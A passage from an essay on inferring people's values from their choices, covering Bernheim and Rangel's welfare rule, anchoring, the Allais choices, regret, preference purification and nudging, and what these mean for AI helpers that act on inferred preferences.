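| Apple, crisps | Apple | Crisps | Undecided |
| Chocolate, crisps | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate is better |

The rule ranks only one of the three pairs. With all three snacks on offer, a helper could rule out the crisps, because chocolate is always better, but couldn't decide between chocolate and the apple. If the chocolate ran out, the helper couldn't rule out either remaining snack.

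The rule leaves some pairs unranked even when the frame never changes. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, a person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but chooses a when all three are available. Under the rule, a is better than b and b is better than c, but a and c are unranked because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule's rankings never form a cycle, so a helper who follows them can't make a series of supposed improvements that leaves the person back where they started.

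The rule gives a range for the mug's value. If a student would choose the mug over any sum up to $3.12 but, after receiving it, would sell it only for more than $7.12, then the mug is better than any sum below $3.12 and worse than any sum above $7.12. The rule doesn't rank the mug against sums between those two amounts.

Bernheim and Rangel treat anchoring in a similar way. They suppose that a person maximises

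u(other goods) + d × v(wine)

where the anchor moves d between a lowest and a highest value. Suppose that u and v are both logarithms, the person has $100, and d ranges from 0.25 to 1. The share spent on wine is d/(1 + d), so the person spends between $20 and $50 depending on the anchor. Every amount in that range is acceptable under the rule, while $10 and $60 are not.

The rule treats both choices in the Allais pattern as values. Gambles 1 and 2 form one pair and Gambles 3 and 4 another, so someone who consistently chooses 1 and 4 has never reversed a choice between the same options. The rule leaves the choice between Gambles 3 and 4 undecided only if the person changes their mind when they see Savage's tickets.

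To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel would allow an economist to discard choices that people make when confused or manipulated. If we discard the choices the worker makes when hungry in the afternoon, the apple becomes the best snack, and if we discard those made when full after lunch, it becomes the worst. But neither hunger nor fullness seems to confuse people about what an apple is, so this rule gives no reason to discard either set of choices.

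Under Bernheim and Rangel's proposal, as Infante and colleagues describe it, a choice is suspect if the person couldn't pay attention, process the information or carry out what they wanted to do. Researchers can test for inattention, but to know that someone failed to do what they wanted, we must already know what they wanted, which is what the rule was supposed to help us find out. Bernheim and Rangel do at least ask economists to state their reasons for discarding a choice and to use objective criteria where possible.

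The word "never" is also a problem because, under noisy rationality, people have some chance of choosing any option by accident. With enough data, an observer would see every comparison reversed and couldn't use the rule to settle any of them. To apply the rule to real records, the observer would first need a model of random slips and a way to tell them from reversals caused by the frame.

The rule also treats bad habits as acceptable choices. Bernheim and Rangel prove that whatever someone chooses from a set, in any frame we count as relevant to welfare, remains an acceptable choice from that set. So if a smoker wishes to quit, the rule can't rank quitting above smoking unless we discard his daily decisions to smoke.

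### What other people would call a mistake

If people can't reliably judge their own choices, perhaps others can. Nearly everyone agrees that the choices in the energy tariff and social security digit examples are mistakes, and an assistant that avoided only such widely recognised mistakes would still be useful. Wide agreement also makes it less likely that the judgment reflects one programmer's tastes.

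Other people's opinions are less help with disputed cases. In the example of the three lunches, observers split almost evenly over what the diner preferred. Armstrong and Mindermann quote a study that compared American and Indian participants and attributed their different explanations of behaviour to contrasting ideas of the person, not to what participants knew. If that is right, giving observers more information wouldn't make them agree.

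Armstrong and Mindermann add that people are partly blind to their own biases. A panel of loss-averse judges may see nothing odd in a seller who wants $7.12 for a mug. The panel's verdict depends on the judges' own biases as well as on the seller's behavior.

Settling such disagreements by vote would be a strange way to find out what one person values. Most people might think it foolish to spend a third of one's income on opera tickets, but that doesn't show that the opera lover is making a mistake.

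### Counting regret as evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose looking for a small set of normative assumptions from which a system could infer the rest. These assumptions concern which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

One possible assumption is that regretting a choice is evidence that it was a mistake. Regret here has its everyday meaning, not the lost utility it refers to in their theorem. Suppose an observer thinks that people regret 60% of their mistakes and 20% of their good choices. If a choice initially seems equally likely to be either, then seeing the person regret it raises the probability of a mistake to 75%. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, but the 60% and the 20% are part of the assumption. They can't be estimated from a record of choices and expressions of regret, because the record doesn't show which choices were mistakes.

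The assumption seems right for the smoker, who regrets each cigarette. It works less well when a good choice turns out badly. Suppose someone values $500,000 at 1 and $2,500,000 at 2. Gamble 2 is then worth 1.09 to them, more than the certain $500,000, so they are right to take it. If they draw ticket 1 and win nothing, they will probably regret their choice bitterly. An observer could ignore any regret that depends on how a gamble turned out, but that is a further assumption.

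Anchoring causes the opposite problem, since people who don't notice the anchor have nothing to regret. With discounting, an observer who relies on regret counts only the later self's view of the earlier self's choices, because regret comes after a choice. A seventy-year-old can regret having saved too little at thirty, but a thirty-year-old can't regret the pleasures they will give up for old age.

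Stating an assumption openly lets people argue with it and lets an observer check whether a conclusion depends on it, though the assumption may still be false. If the smoker's regret, his attempts to quit and his friends' opinions all support the same conclusion, it matters less which of them the observer trusts.

### From is to ought

Armstrong and Mindermann treat their impossibility theorem as an instance of Hume's is-ought gap, with behaviour as the "is" and values as the "ought".

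One might object that what a person values is also a fact. A doctor can measure someone's blood pressure without deciding whether to treat it, and an observer could find out that someone values the vegetarian meal without saying that anyone ought to serve it. On this view, the question of what anyone ought to do arises only when a helper decides how to act.

But doctors agree on what blood pressure is, whereas an observer measuring what the diner values must first say whether valuing something means choosing it, wanting it on reflection, or not regretting it. Each definition makes the question a factual one, but the answer depends on the definition. If the diner eats donuts, plans to eat vegetables and regrets neither, learning more about the diner won't settle which definition to use.

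The choice of definition for "value" need not be arbitrary. We have good reason to reject one under which no one can make a mistake, or one that would have us ignore everything people say about themselves. But those reasons depend on how we want to use the word.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues think that preference purification rests on a false picture of people, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside each person, surrounded by faulty psychology. The agent knows what it wants, but because of the faulty psychology it is distracted and misinformed, and its decisions are not carried out properly. Economists try to work out what the agent would have chosen without these errors.

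No psychologist has found such an agent. Infante and colleagues note that rational choices need a psychological explanation just as much as irrational ones do, and the model doesn't offer one. The reflective system 2 would be such an agent only if it could make consistent choices on its own. There is no obvious reason to think it can, since it evolved later than the automatic system 1, and perhaps mainly to support it.

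They apply this criticism to a method that closely resembles bias-aware inverse planning. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has given inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to these answers, including a parameter for loss aversion and a curve w(p) for how strongly the patient weighs each probability p. The doctor then removes the loss aversion, replaces the curve with the true probabilities, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

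Prospect theory can explain the Allais choices if w(1) − w(0.99) is sufficiently larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10). In other words, going from a 99% chance to certainty matters more to people than going from 10% to 11%. The doctor's method treats this as an error in handling probabilities. But people who make the Allais choices have just read the probabilities, and if asked how likely they were to get nothing from Gamble 2, they would say 1%. So their behaving as if they had false beliefs doesn't show that they have them.

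The same objection applies to the planners in this literature. A model with a utility function and a bias may predict someone's choices well without either corresponding to anything in their head. Infante and colleagues accept such models as a way of making inconsistent data consistent, and object only to the claim that the resulting preferences were the person's real ones. A doctor who has to decide tonight may reasonably use such a model of a patient's preferences.

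Defenders of purification have replied that they don't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be those that meet a standard of consistency, even if no part of the person could have reasoned their way to them.

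That avoids an implausible psychology, but consistency alone doesn't determine how much a student values the mug. A student would be consistent in valuing it at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both, so we need some further standard to choose between the two values.

Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues criticise, thinks that preferences are usually good evidence about people's welfare when they are well informed and looking after their own interests, but he doesn't equate welfare with satisfying preferences. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), their reply to him, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. An observer who followed Hausman would treat a choice as one piece of evidence about welfare and wouldn't need to recover a complete ranking of outcomes, but would still need an account of what welfare is.

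### Preferences that people make up when asked

The anchoring experiments raise a more basic doubt about whether there is a preference to infer. If a random number can change what someone will pay, perhaps the person had no price in mind before the question, and asking helped to create the preference.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called the pattern coherent arbitrariness. As Bernheim and Rangel describe it, people choose consistently for any given anchor, even though the anchor is arbitrary. Someone may offer too much for every bottle on a list and still offer more for the better ones. An economist who saw only those offers would find orderly preferences, and might not suspect that a different anchor would have changed every offer.

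Consistent choices therefore don't prove that a person has stable values. The choices aren't random either. The ranking of the bottles may stay the same whatever the anchor, and so may the judgement that $500 is too much for any of them. An observer could infer these and represent the rest as a range of prices. A shopping assistant could then buy at any price within that range, but it shouldn't claim to have discovered what the wine was worth to the person it shops for.

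In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and other colleagues argue against treating preferences as basic, either in describing people or in deciding what AI systems should do. They think preferences come from values and reasons, which a ranking of options largely leaves out. One diner may order the vegetarian meal out of concern for animals and another for heart health. Both rank it above steak, but only the diner concerned about health would be happy with grilled fish.

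A defender of inverse planning can reply that we should offer both diners fish. If the utility function depends on features of a meal, such as its effects on animals and on health, enough varied choices will let us tell the two diners apart. This reply is convincing when people trade their reasons off against one another, but weaker when they can't compare those reasons, as with health and enjoyment for SuperReasoner, because no number then represents the choice correctly.

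Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant, like a good doctor, would do more than maximise a client's inferred utility. But the people negotiating would soon have to decide whether an assistant should bring a donut to a dieter who asks for one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the criticism and adds that current methods of training language models treat people's preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as uniform and unchanging.

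### When thinking isn't worth the trouble

Even staying on a more expensive energy tariff may not be an error once we count the effort of comparing tariffs. Suppose a customer could save $30 a year by spending three hours comparing them. If they would pay more than $10 to avoid each hour of this, they are right to stay with their supplier for the year. We should then infer from their choice that they dislike comparing tariffs, rather than that they want to pay more for energy.

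Resource rationality extends this defence to many biases. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea that apparent mistakes are the best use of limited thinking in the environments where people evolved. They doubt that researchers could work this out in practice, and they reject the underlying assumption that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A craving for sugar may have helped our ancestors reproduce without being good for a modern diner by their own standards.

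We can partly test whether effort explains a choice by removing the effort. If a free service compares the tariffs and the customer switches at once, they wanted the cheaper tariff but not the work of comparing. If they refuse, something else, such as loyalty or distrust, keeps them on their current tariff.

Savage's tickets do the same for the Allais choices by reducing the problem to a table that anyone can read in a minute. Some people switch when they see the principle explained. Those who understand it and still prefer Gambles 1 and 4 aren't saving mental effort by doing so. Effort doesn't explain much about anchoring either, because no amount of thinking would lead someone to their own true price for a wine if they don't have one.

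### Who gets to call it a mistake?

Infante and colleagues say that a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is overruling the child's wish for a real pleasure, for the child's own good. The parent doesn't claim that the child has made an error. Sunstein and Thaler hope to avoid treating adults this way. They want policies that make people better off "as judged by themselves", and describe the choices they discourage as ones people would reject on reflection.

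That description depends on knowing what people would choose without their errors. If there is no fact about what they would choose, as with Joe's cake and fruit, a planner who promotes the fruit is choosing between two things Joe wants, not correcting his error. This may still be a good policy, but the planner should defend it as paternalism.

Sunstein and Thaler reply that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and if the display determines what people take, the manager can't just defer to what they would have taken anyway. The same is true of a recommender, which has to show some post first. The argument is strong for the order of the dishes, but it doesn't justify removing the cake, because nobody has to do that.

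Hausman and Welch have a different worry, which applies even to nudges that help. Someone who gives Joe reasons to eat fruit leaves the decision to him, while someone who moves the cake to the back relies on a weakness in how he decides. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their own framework misses this distinction because it doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. A helper that maximises someone's inferred utility therefore has no reason to respect their control over their own life unless the utility function includes it.

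Sugden proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without asking which preferences explain their choices. People who know that their choices depend on how options are framed might still want their representatives to respect those choices. This approach protects the opera lover and the person who just likes donuts. It works less well for the people who gave up money to keep limits on their phones, because they were paying to have fewer opportunities in the evening.

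A helper can offer such a limit without first deciding whether scrolling is a mistake. The user decides whether to accept it, and so chooses between their afternoon and evening preferences. The helper still has to decide what to do when the same user asks to remove the limit at eleven at night. With a twenty-minute delay, like the one some participants had in that experiment, neither preference fully determines the outcome.
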